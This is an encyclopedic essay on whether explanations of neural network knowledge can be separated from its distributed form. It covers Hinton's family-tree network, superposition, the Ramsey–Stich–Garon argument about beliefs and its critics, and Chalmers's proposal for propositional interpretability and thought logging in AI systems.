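# Whether explanations of neural network representations can be separated from their distributed form

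## What does it mean for knowledge to be distributed, and for an explanation to be separate from it?

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple elements that pass numbers to one another. An automatic procedure trains it by adjusting its settings until it answers a set of examples correctly. Nobody writes the resulting knowledge into the network as a list of statements, and no such list is found there after training. An explanation, however, consists of statements, or at least of separate parts that a person can name and examine one by one. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether such parts can be extracted from a trained network, and what is lost if they are.

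Researchers call the elements units, or neurons, since they are rough counterparts of nerve cells; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the connections between them to synapses. Each unit holds a single number at a time. Units form layers: an input layer that receives the case at hand, an output layer that gives the answer, and usually some layers in between. Every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that fixes how strongly one unit drives the next. A unit multiplies each number coming in by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In the network that Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained, the two steps were

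x_j = Σ_i w_ji · y_i  and  y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j))

Here y_i is the number in unit i of the layer below, w_ji is the weight from unit i to unit j, and x_j is the total input to unit j. The curve converts that total to a value between 0 and 1.

A network's lasting knowledge is in its weights, which stay fixed after training, while the numbers in its units change with every input. A layer's activation is the list of numbers its units hold while the network processes one input. This list is also a point in a space with one axis for each unit.

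Duede (2023) points out in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that the mathematical particulars of a network are open to direct inspection. Anyone with the file can print every weight, but because of the form the knowledge takes, the printout does not show which general rules the weights implement, or whether a given group of them corresponds to anything in particular in the world.

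### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to put knowledge into a network is to give each thing its own unit, such as one for chimpanzees, one for gorillas and one for onions. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

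The sharing extends to the weights. A filing cabinet keeps each record in its own place whether or not anybody is reading it. In a distributed memory, Hinton and colleagues write, "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere". The network can rebuild a pattern when a fragment of it arrives, because training has set the weights so that the fragment completes itself. But each weight helps to store many patterns, and there is no spot where one particular memory sits. (Some philosophers went on to argue that such a store contains no separate beliefs.)

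In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, which slightly changes many of the weights leading out of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares units with it, so the network now also leans towards gorillas liking onions, which nobody taught it. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections undo the change in the part of the pattern common to all apes and leave it in the part specific to chimpanzees. In a local code, changing the weights of the chimpanzee unit does not affect the gorilla unit, so the designer has to add another mechanism to get the same generalisation. The drawback of the distributed code is that the fact about chimpanzees is, for a while, partly a fact about apes, to a degree that depends on what else the network has learned.

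Distributed codes can also be more efficient than local ones. Suppose that units must register where a point lies in a k-dimensional space, and that each unit responds to any point inside its own zone. If the zones are small and do not overlap, the code is local, and its accuracy grows only with the k-th root of the number of units. In six dimensions, doubling the accuracy takes 64 times as many units. If the zones are large and overlap, the accuracy is instead proportional to n · r^(k−1), for n units with zones of radius r. Hinton and colleagues calculate that doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the code 32 times as accurate. This method, which they call coarse coding, works as long as few points are present at once. It makes individual units harder to interpret, because enlarging the zones makes the whole pattern more exact but each unit's response less specific.

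The philosopher Tim van Gelder's "What is the 'D' in 'PDP'?" (1991) examines what makes a representation distributed. PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, the name this research then went by. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he found people using the word "distributed" for quite different things. Some meant only that a representation is extended, or takes up many units. This explains why damage to one unit does little harm, but a mental image laid out across the surface of the brain is extended too, and hardly anyone would call it distributed. Others meant coarse coding. Van Gelder set a stronger condition, that the same units or weights carry several contents at once. He called this superposition, a word that later researchers have mostly narrowed to networks that represent more features than they have units. Superposition in his sense comes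 in degrees, since some of the units or weights may serve only some of the contents.

In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), van Gelder concluded that distributed schemes are essentially incompatible with symbolic ones, in which separate symbols stand for separate things. Hinton and colleagues had taken nearly the opposite view. They saw a distributed network as one way of implementing psychology's more abstract schemes, such as diagrams of linked concepts or lists of if-then rules, though they added that these schemes describe the underlying mechanism only approximately. On their view, a network can be explained in symbols, and the question is how inaccurate the explanation is. LibreTexts gives a reason to doubt that van Gelder's definition separates distributed schemes from symbolic ones as he intended. Traditional symbolic theories also describe concepts as sets of features,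 and although many concepts share a feature, these descriptions are easy to read.

### Hinton's family-tree network

A small experiment by Hinton in 1986 falls between the two positions. He drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Using twelve relationship words (such as father, aunt and nephew), he turned the trees into 104 facts, each consisting of a person, a relationship and the person or people related to the first in that way. Given "Colin" and "has aunt", the network was supposed to switch on the output units for both of Colin's aunts.

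Hinton deliberately made the input local, with one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each relationship, so nothing in the input indicated that any two people were alike. The 24 person units fed a group of only six units, and the relationship units fed another six. Both groups fed a layer of twelve units, followed by a layer of six and then the 24 outputs. The network therefore had to represent each person as a pattern over six units, and training alone determined which pattern. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and kept four back. He did this twice, from different random starting weights. One run got all four unseen facts right, and the other got three.

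He then looked at the weights running from the 24 people into their six units. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units did not code nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had very similar patterns, and what the network learned from one family carried over to the other. Unit 2 coded generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and Unit 6 coded the branch of the family. The inputs did not include generation or branch. The network learned to code them because they make the 104 facts easier to produce.

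None of the six units coded the first person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. His explanation was that each of the twelve relationship words already determines the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex is redundant. One of the six relationship units was devoted to the sex of the answer. The units coded what the task required, whereas someone guessing from general knowledge about families would have expected sex to be one of the main features.

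So parts of a distributed code were readable, with some reservations. Hinton described three of the six person units in words and left the other three unlabelled. He also shrank all the weights by 0.2 per cent after every update, so that a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. He said he did this to make the network easier to interpret, but he noted that it sometimes spread one feature over two units, each with weights half the size, because the shrinkage penalizes two half-size weights less than one full-size weight.

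This code is distributed with respect to people, since all six units help to code each of the 24 people, but it is nearly local with respect to generations, which unit 2 encodes. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define distribution as a many-to-many relation between two sets of things, such as concepts and neurons, and compare calling a code distributed to calling an object "moving", which requires a frame of reference. *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* (2000), a commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, holds that almost all representations have both local and distributed aspects, depending on which properties of the data are considered.

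### Turning the axes

The frame of reference includes the axes along which one reads an activation. For example, a layer might have two units and represent two concepts, A and B. A contributes (1, 1) to the activation when it is present, and B contributes (1, −1). If both are present, their contributions are added.

| Present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum ÷ √2 | Difference ÷ √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
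| A | 1 | 1 | √2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 | √2 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | √2 | √2 |

Unit 1 has the same value for A as for B. Unit 2 distinguishes A from B when exactly one of them is present, but has the same value when both are present as when neither is. Each concept involves both units and each unit responds to both concepts, so the code is distributed by Hinton and colleagues' definition. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, we read the sum and difference of the two units instead of the units themselves. One new axis then responds only to A and the other only to B. The code is now local, although only the directions in which we measure the activation have changed.

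Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, make the same point in reverse. They start with one feature per neuron and apply the same 45-degree rotation, after which every neuron responds to both features. The rotation loses no information and keeps the two feature directions at right angles. A neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated things because of the coordinate system. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this the trivial sense of "distributed" and sets it aside because a rotation doesn't change the geometry.

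It is trivial only if we already know the right angle. In the example we know the two directions because we chose them, but a real layer may have thousands of axes and comes with no list of concepts. The units' own axes also matter to the computation, because the curve in the second equation acts on each unit separately and would give different results along other axes. And a rotation gives only as many axes as there are units. When a network represents more features than it has units (superposition in the narrower sense), some of their directions must overlap, and no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

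Olah uses a set of coloured shapes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe to distinguish the kinds of distributed code that remain after setting rotation aside. In one kind, which Olah calls composition, each colour and each shape has its own neuron, so a green square activates two of them. Objects are then distributed over features, much as the people in Hinton's example were. Composition helps explanation because a few readable parts cover many combinations. A dense code can instead give every coloured shape its own arbitrary pattern over just four neurons, the way four binary digits can number sixteen items. This uses fewer neurons, but a simple weighted sum can no longer pick out most colours and shapes. Both codes are called "distributed", although only the first is close to being an explanation already.

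### Content and vehicle

*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes a representation as something inside a system that stands for something else, often outside the system. Philosophers distinguish a representation's content from its vehicle. The content is what the representation is about, such as a dog's head, a curve, or a generation of a family. The vehicle is the state that carries the content, which in a network may be the value of a unit, a direction in the space of activations, or a set of weights. On a map, the vehicle might be a line of ink whose content is a river.

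The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* applies this distinction to research on neural networks, where "feature" has been used both for what does the representing and for what is represented. One influential paper mostly uses the word for things in the network, connected by weights, and another mostly for properties of the input to which neurons respond, though each sometimes uses it the other way. This sometimes matters, because "the network has a feature for dogs" may mean that dogs make a difference to what the network does or that some identifiable part of it is a dog detector, and evidence for one claim is not by itself evidence for the other. It is safer to use "feature" for the property and "vehicle" for the direction that represents it.

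In *Distributed Representation*, van Gelder blamed a related mistake for part of the confusion behind resistance to his conclusions. He argued that people habitually assume representations have the properties of their contents. Generation and nationality are separate matters, but a network need not represent them in separate parts. Conversely, the patterns for A and B, (1, 1) and (1, −1), share all their units, but A and B may have nothing to do with each other.

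Working out what a unit or pattern represents is also harder than finding it. To avoid questions about whether his network really understood what "old" means, Hinton proposed listing the people for whom a unit is active. The list is exact but less informative than the word "old", which also implies something about people who are not on the list. Duede is more sceptical. He argues that the available evidence does not support a general belief that a network's units and weights represent individual aspects of the world. He would treat the network as a highly idealised model whose inputs and outputs have a clear meaning, while most of its inner parts may have none.

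### Four senses of separation

"Separating the explanation from the network" can mean four different things. A method can achieve one and fail at the other three, and quite a few disputes in this field are between people who have different ones in mind.

The most modest way to separate an explanation from distributed knowledge is to restate the knowledge in other terms. Hinton gives the example of a unit that becomes active when the first person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, and that then makes an old person a more likely answer. This can be stated as a rule, "the husband of an old woman is old", which a reader can understand without knowing what a unit is. But anybody who knows what a husband is could have written the rule without examining the network. The rule is true of the families in the trees, but showing that it is also true of the network requires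 separate evidence.

Isolating the vehicle of a piece of knowledge means showing that a particular unit, direction or group of weights carries that content and little else. Ideally, one could alter that part and leave the rest intact. Unit 2 is a fair candidate for the part that carries generation, but no part is devoted to the single fact that Colin has two aunts. A successful readout is not enough to show that such a part exists. Olah imagines a local code with one neuron for each pair of colour and shape. A simple detector trained on those neurons would easily find "red" by adding up the red circle, the red square and so on, but the detector would be supplying the grouping, and Olah does not think that such a code should count as having a feature for red.

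A restatement may also replace the network. For the family trees, this only requires writing down who is whose parent and defining the twelve relationships. The definitions would answer all four of the held-back questions, including the one that the second run got wrong. That makes them better than the network for answering questions about families, but a flawed account of that network, because they miss its mistake. Anyone judging a replacement has to decide beforehand whether it should match the world or the network, since it cannot match both where the network is wrong.

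The fourth achievement is to check the explanation by some means other than the method that produced it. If an analyst labels unit 2 "generation" after seeing which people activate it, scoring the label by whether the same people activate the unit will give an excellent result but test nothing. A test needs evidence the analyst did not use to choose the label, such as the unit's response to new people added to the tree, or the effect of deliberately changing the unit. An explanation that can be tested this way is separate in a stronger sense than the other three achievements provide, because it could turn out to be false. An explanation that can be checked only by repeating its own derivation still depends on the network, even if it is easy to read.

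### Where a loss would show

Anyone who claims that an explanation loses nothing has to say what they compared. The obvious choice is to compare outputs, checking whether the explanation, or something built from it, gives the same answers as the network. Even then, the result depends on how finely the outputs are compared. Hinton counted a test answer as correct when the right output units were above 0.5 and all the others were below. In every test case, he also saw slight activity in the output unit for the corresponding person in the other family. A set of kinship definitions matches the network's answers in the cases the network got right, but the definitions leave out this slight activity, which is a visible effect of the sharing between the two family trees.

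One can also compare activations. This requires some way of turning the explanation back into numbers, which a sentence does not provide by itself. Given such a way, the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

R² = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the true activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the mean activation, and E is the average over inputs. The numerator is the reconstruction error, and the denominator is the error from always guessing the mean. A score of 1 means exact recovery, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and a negative score means it is worse. Shi and colleagues apply the same formula to one feature at a time, replacing h and ĥ with the feature's true and recovered values.

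An explanation can score very differently on the whole activation than on a single feature. In the example of two concepts on two units, suppose that A is present in half of all inputs and B, independently, in one out of a hundred. Suppose also that an explanation recovers A perfectly but captures only the average of B. The variance due to A is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the variance due to B is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, so the explanation's score for the whole activation is 1 − 0.0198/0.5198, or about 0.96. Its score for B alone is 0. If only B decides the network's answer, the explanation recovers 96 per cent of the variance but misses everything that determines the answer.

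The strictest comparison is between an explanation and the steps of the network's computation. A lookup table of the 104 family facts could reproduce every correct answer without using generation, branch or nationality. An intervention is needed to distinguish it from an explanation in which generation is an intermediate step. One could give the network "Colin" as input, force unit 2 to the value it has for Colin's grandparents, and see whether the answers move up the family tree. If the network uses generation as a step, they should. The lookup table has no such step to alter, so it gives no prediction. Hinton's paper reports an interpretation of unit 2 but not this test. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The fourth is finding that behaviour is unchanged when an activation is replaced with its reconstruction. The sixth requires the explanation to predict how changes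 it was not fitted to will affect both the inside of the network and its output.

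## Does a distributed store contain separate beliefs that could serve as reasons?

No part of Hinton's family-tree network held the single fact that Colin has two aunts. Yet people usually explain one another's behaviour by citing a single belief, as in "she took an umbrella because she believed it would rain". In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works the way some neural networks do, nobody has beliefs of this kind.

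Connectionism models the mind with neural networks. Many philosophers treat folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, as a rough theory. Eliminativism about beliefs is the view that beliefs do not exist. Ramsey and colleagues defended only the conditional claim that if a certain family of connectionist models is right about human memory, then eliminativism about beliefs is also right. They thought it too early to tell whether the models were right. Someone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can accept the conditional and conclude that the models are wrong, and Ramsey and colleagues expected some of connectionism's sharpest critics to do so.

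A better theory can correct an old one without rejecting the things it described. Astronomers still accepted that planets exist after Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was wrong about them, whereas chemists stopped believing in phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. For Ramsey and colleagues, whether an old entity survives depends on whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to identify with it. They admit that nobody has a general test for this and that it is a judgement call. They therefore had to show that some networks contain nothing similar enough to a belief.

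### What everyday explanation assumes

They use the term propositional modularity for the folk-psychological assumption that beliefs are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other beliefs and behaviour. "Semantically interpretable" means that a belief has a definite content, and that this content is what matters for prediction. For example, people who believe that snow in the mountains delays the train, and then hear that it has snowed there, typically come to expect a late train, however else they differ.

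"Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay as they were. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that this definition is slightly too strict, because a man who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something, and so loses a small cluster of beliefs.

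The causal part matters most for reasons, and Ramsey and colleagues illustrate it with Inspector Clouseau. The butler has told Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has shut for the season and that the morning train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough to support this conclusion, but common sense assumes that there is a fact about which one he used, or whether he used both. He may have known for months that the hotel was shut without using that knowledge to reach his conclusion. A belief that someone holds is their reason only if it helped cause the conclusion on that occasion, even if it would have supported the conclusion equally well.

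Older models of memory fit this picture easily. In a semantic network of the kind the psychologists Collins and Quillian developed, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. One can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, and check whether a given search through memory reached it.

Some neural networks also store beliefs separately. If one unit stands for dogs and another for fur, a strong connection between them can count as the belief that dogs have fur. The argument concerns networks that meet three conditions. First, nobody can isolate the part of their weights and biases that stores a given proposition (a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its total input). Second, their hidden units, the ones between input and output, can't naturally be read as symbols. Third, their builders offer them as accounts of thinking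 itself that compete with the older models, not as accounts of the machinery on which a symbolic system might run.

### Network A and Network B

Ramsey and colleagues built an example of such a network, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the inputs encode an animal and the other eight encode a property, so "Dogs have fur" is the string 11000011 00001111. They trained this network, called Network A, on 16 sentences by backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce errors, until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

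| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats | true | true | true | *true* | *false* | false | false |
| Fish | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

The training sentences did not include the two entries in italics, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". When the experimenters presented them after training, the network gave the right answer to both. This answers critics who claimed that such networks cannot generalise.

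The network needs its hidden units for this task. If each animal and each property contributed a fixed score, and the answer were "true" whenever their sum reached a threshold, dogs would need a higher score than fish because dogs have legs and fish don't. But dogs would also need a lower score than fish because fish have fins and dogs don't. No scores can meet both conditions, so the network has to combine animal and property in a less simple way.

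The network does this with 73 numbers: 64 weights into the hidden units, four weights out of them, and five biases. Each number is used for more than one sentence. An input unit set to 0 sends nothing to the hidden units, so "Dogs have fur" uses the weights from only eight of the 16 input units. "Cats have fur" uses six of the same eight. All four hidden units contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that "It simply makes no sense to ask" whether the representation of one particular proposition played a causal role in the computation.

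A few rules summarize what the network has learned. Dogs and cats have fur, paws, fleas and legs, fish have scales, fins and gills, and neither group has the other's features. These rules give the right answer for all 16 training sentences and for the two new ones. The argument is only that no part of the network encodes one of those sentences, which is consistent with this summary. Someone could know the rules and still not know whether the network used "Dogs have legs" when it answered "Cats have legs".

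Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differ from those of Network A in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponds to the extra sentence. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would indefinitely many others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. Ramsey and colleagues also conclude that these networks share no feature that connectionist theory can describe, and so do not form a real kind in that theory, although common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a real psychological kind.

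The widespread differences between Networks A and B do not show how much of the network the extra sentence occupies, because two networks trained on the same 16 sentences from different random starting weights would normally differ in many places too. The paper's input codes also allow the sentence to be added with a much smaller change. The code for "eggs" switches on three input units. One of them is also in the code for "fins", and the other two stay at 0 for all 16 original sentences. One could therefore keep Network A and reset only the eight weights that run from those two units to the hidden layer, choosing values that make up for the half of the "fins" code that "eggs" lacks. "Fish have eggs" would then produce the same hidden activation as "Fish have fins", and so the answer "true". None of the 16 original answers could change, and restoring the eight weights would delete the new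 sentence.

This trick works because "eggs" has its own input units, which makes the code partly local. It would not work for "Dogs have fur". It also does not add exactly one sentence, since the network would now treat eggs like fins for dogs and cats as well. Still, a network can store most of its content in distributed form and allow a clean addition at one point, but nothing in training favored that solution.

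### Where the beliefs might be

The model is tiny, and critics doubted that anything like it would scale up to thousands of propositions or could explain how Henry learns where the keys are from hearing one sentence. Ramsey and colleagues reply that these objections don't affect their argument, which only claims what follows if such networks are good models of memory. If they are bad models, the argument still stands but has no consequences for anybody's beliefs.

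Other critics accepted the network and looked for beliefs inside it. Some suggested that it might contain a discrete code that nobody had noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, and a person reading the raw memory would struggle to find the sentence, but somebody who understood the system could erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument that came close to ruling out a hidden code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their case, but they insisted that critics had to give some reason to expect one.

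In 1990 nobody had a general method for finding separate beliefs in a network. Researchers now have methods such as sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, and techniques for editing single facts in a language model. The concession therefore makes the philosophical question partly empirical, although a dictionary of features such as "dog" and "fur" would not yet encode the sentence that connects them.

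Another suggestion was that a belief is an activation pattern. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other sentences produce their own patterns. Ramsey and colleagues reply that activation patterns don't last long enough to be beliefs. A person can know for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with countless other things, while rarely thinking about it. But a network has at most one activation pattern at a time, and it has the pattern for a sentence only while processing that sentence.

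That reply led some critics to identify the belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Network A is always disposed to reach the point for "Dogs have fur" if someone enters the sentence, just as sugar is soluble even when it is nowhere near water. Dispositions last, and a network can have many at once, but Ramsey and colleagues object that these dispositions cannot act separately. If Clouseau's memory were such a network, it would have one disposition concerning the hotel and another concerning the train, but both would rest on the same weights. When the network responded to the butler's story, nothing would determine whether the hotel disposition had contributed and the train disposition had not.

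The argument depends mostly on this last reply. An activation can be a separate state but does not endure. A disposition does endure, but they claim it cannot be active while its neighbours are idle. Forster and Saidel (1994) attacked this claim in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. They took the argument to assume that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too, and they built a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted. The difficulty for any example of this kind is to show that the part added or deleted is itself distributed, which it was not in the "eggs" case above.

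### Symbols as an approximation, or one level up

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky wanted to keep symbolic descriptions without placing symbols in the network. In the models described in Smolensky (1988), *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, the numbers correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. A belief about coffee would appear at that level as a large pattern of features, which would vary with whether the coffee was in a cup or a jar. He compared the way symbolic models of thought approximate connectionist models to the way classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. According to Smolensky (1987), *Connectionist Reduction of Rule Interpretation*, a description of the brain at the level of these features also matches the connectionist model only to a good approximation.

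If he is right, "Clouseau inferred it from the hotel's being shut" could be approximately true of a system that contains no separate belief about the hotel. Ramsey and colleagues noticed that the comparison with classical and quantum mechanics is more favorable to beliefs than their own position was, because physicists who adopted quantum mechanics did not clearly have to give up the objects of classical mechanics. Ramsey and colleagues thought beliefs were better compared to caloric, the fluid that people once identified with heat, which scientists abandoned when heat turned out to be molecular motion.

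The two comparisons have different implications for an explanation in terms of beliefs. Classical mechanics has known limits, and a physicist can say in advance that the error will be small for large, slow bodies. For the analogy to work for beliefs, someone would have to specify what a description of a network as a set of separate beliefs approximates, and when its errors are small. For Network A, the short rules about mammals and fish give the exact answers to the sentences in the table, but they don't show, even approximately, which stored sentence was responsible for an answer.

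In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought needs symbols that combine like words in a sentence. Their main evidence was that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A system of symbols has this property because it can put the same parts in a different order. They concluded that the mind is not connectionist at the level at which its states represent the world, and that networks may at most describe the machinery that runs a symbolic system.

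On that view, beliefs can be separate even when the weights are entangled, because beliefs belong to a higher level, just as a document's sentences are separate even though the same processor circuits handle all of them. Ramsey and colleagues do not dispute this, but they exclude such cases by requiring that the network be a model of thinking and not of its machinery. A theorist can decide to interpret a model that way, but whether a trained network meets the condition is a question of fact, since it may or may not have come to implement something like a set of symbols.

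Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a gap in Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against networks. They accept that a network can implement a symbolic computer, but their argument does not exempt such networks, so it would prove that even these cannot combine meanings. Chalmers traced the mistake to their main example, a local network, and to their assumption that a distributed code is just a single unit spread out. In a local code, switching on the units for "girl", "loves" and "John" gives the same result whether the girl loves John or John loves the girl. In a distributed code, the pattern for John can change with his role in the sentence. Chalmers cites a network built by the psychologist Jeffrey Elman in which "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" leave different patterns.

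An active thought can therefore have structure even if no part of it has a fixed place. Clouseau's idle belief about the train is a harder case. While he isn't thinking about the train, the belief has no activation and only the weights remain, and it was already unclear whether the weights store it separately from his other beliefs.

### Whether a belief needs a part of its own

Egan accepted nearly everything that the argument claims about networks and rejected the conclusion. In her reconstruction it has four steps:

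1. The network has no discrete, identifiable parts that represent single propositions.
2. So the representation of a single proposition plays no causal role in the network's computation.
3. Folk psychology implies that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
4. So if networks like this are the best models of human thinking, folk psychology is false.

Egan grants that many networks lack such parts. It follows that their representations are causally idle only if a representation needs its own discrete part to have effects, and she finds no argument for this in the paper. Higher-level causes often look arbitrary in lower-level terms. A gene's complicated chemical structure probably has no special significance in the laws of biochemistry, but geneticists still say that a particular gene causes sickle-cell anaemia. In the same way, a belief could be a discrete cause in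 psychological terms even if the weights that realise it form no natural unit in a description of the network.

She adds that children can attribute beliefs and desires competently by the age of six or seven, though no study suggests that they have any opinion about how a brain stores them. On what she calls the minimalist reading, folk psychology is committed only to internal states that have contents and cause behaviour, however those states are built. It could still turn out false, for example if Martians were steering most people's limbs and mouths by remote control, because those people's own beliefs would then not be causing what they did. Discovering that memory is distributed would not show that beliefs don't cause behaviour.

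This is a strong reply to the claim that beliefs do not exist, but a less complete one about Clouseau. Egan agrees that folk psychology needs one belief to be able to act while another stays idle, so something must make it true that the hotel belief was active. The natural candidate is what would have happened without that belief. In a semantic network, one can delete the node and run the inference again, and geneticists can compare people with and without the gene. In Network A, if some adjustment of the 73 numbers reverses the answer to "Dogs have fur" and leaves the other 15 answers correct, then countless slightly different adjustments do the same, and they may produce different answers to sentences outside the list. What the network would have done "without that belief" then depends on which adjustment one picks. This might not matter much for a large network if all the reasonable ways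 of removing a belief gave the same result, but that would have to be checked case by case.

The philosopher Martin Davies reached an eliminativist conclusion by a different route, which Egan also discusses. Somebody who knows what a bachelor is can infer that Oscar is unmarried from the fact that he is a bachelor, and can infer the same about Elmer. Davies held that common sense treats both inferences as exercises of one ability, which requires a single inner mechanism. Distributed networks typically have no such mechanism. In Smolensky's coffee example, the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar resemble each other but share no identical part. Davies concluded that if the mind is a network of this sort, people do not have concepts and are not thinkers in the ordinary sense. He thought the only way to avoid this conclusion was behaviourism, which places no conditions on what goes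 on inside. Egan answers that the requirement of a single mechanism comes from the computer model of the mind, which had dominated philosophy for twenty years, and that ordinary people were never committed to it.

Andy Clark, a philosopher sympathetic to connectionism, conceded more by accepting that beliefs need not be straightforward causes. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994), a review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*, traces this to a view he borrows from Daniel Dennett, that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by crediting it with beliefs and desires really has them. Stich also reports that Clark treats having a concept as having a bundle of skills, which may depend on quite unrelated mechanisms. On Dennett's view, a robot that looks up every response in an enormous table would also have beliefs. To exclude it, Clark adds that a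 being with a concept must be able to recognise that it misapplied the concept in the past, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving it.

Stich replies that his cat could not meet the requirement about recognising mistakes, and that his family would object to the claim that it has no beliefs. His more serious complaint is that philosophers in the debate, himself included, had made claims about what ordinary people assume about beliefs without collecting evidence, even though research on how people imagine moving objects had shown that everyday theories can be surprising in their details. He also doubts that the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think they are.

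Clark's solution would let Clouseau have beliefs but not reasons, at least in the sense in which a reason is the belief that produced the conclusion. If a belief is a pattern in behaviour and not a cause of it, then both of Clouseau's beliefs fit his behaviour equally well, and the question of which one he acted on has no answer.

### Finding propositions in AI systems

The same question arises for trained AI systems, where it has practical consequences. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) aims to explain a system in terms of propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or assigning a probability to something. He contrasts this with finding the concepts a system uses, which is what much current research does.

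Identifying a belief requires finding both a proposition and the system's attitude towards it. Concepts alone do not determine a proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The attitude matters because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. Sparse autoencoders mostly yield concepts. Chalmers thinks a few of their features may correspond to whole propositions, but he rules out a separate feature for every proposition, so researchers also need to find out how a network combines concepts into propositions.

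A method by Feng and colleagues partly succeeds in extracting separate propositions from a network's activations. One probe (a small classifier trained on activations) picks out the names in a text, and another picks out the countries. A third determines which name the network has tied to which country, using a part of the activation space where the patterns for connected items have similar values. Together they produce a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works in small artificial worlds with a fixed vocabulary, which is far from reading off whatever a system thinks. Chalmers also notes that probes address something like belief, and that there is no obvious way to extend them to goals or probabilities.

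He uses two principles from the philosophy of mind to decide what a state represents. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a unit that responds to cats represents cats. The second is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it, so if strengthening a state makes the system talk about cats, this is evidence that the state represents cats. Neither principle seems sufficient alone. The first works well for perception but badly for notions such as addition or democracy, and the second often leaves several interpretations open.

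Chalmers divides attitudes much as the 1990 critics did, placing lasting beliefs in the weights and active judgements in the activations. He holds that a network can have both even if its architecture is not built around them, and refers to Ramsey and colleagues for the opposing view without answering it in detail. For readers who doubt that AI systems have minds, he proposes a broader notion of attitude that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70. This broader notion makes attitudes much easier to find, but it doesn't by itself separate one stored belief from another.

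He aims for a "thought logging" system that would take the full computational state of an AI system and list its attitudes as they change. In his chess example, the log would record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for any q, and so has endlessly many beliefs. He suggests restricting the log to active judgements or to the most significant attitudes.

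A log of this kind for Clouseau would list his beliefs about the hotel and the train, and then his judgement that the butler was lying, but it would not contain his reason for that judgement. Chalmers proposes an extension, reason logging, which would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one had played a substantial part in forming it. Drawing that link for Clouseau requires some way to tell the effects of the hotel belief from those of the train belief, and Ramsey and colleagues held that there is no way to do this in a network like Network A.

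## How do people give explicit reasons for what they know only tacitly?

We can ask Clouseau, but not Network A, whether he relied on his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train, and he will probably have an answer. Psychologists have tested how far to trust such answers by setting up choices whose causes they knew but the participants did not.

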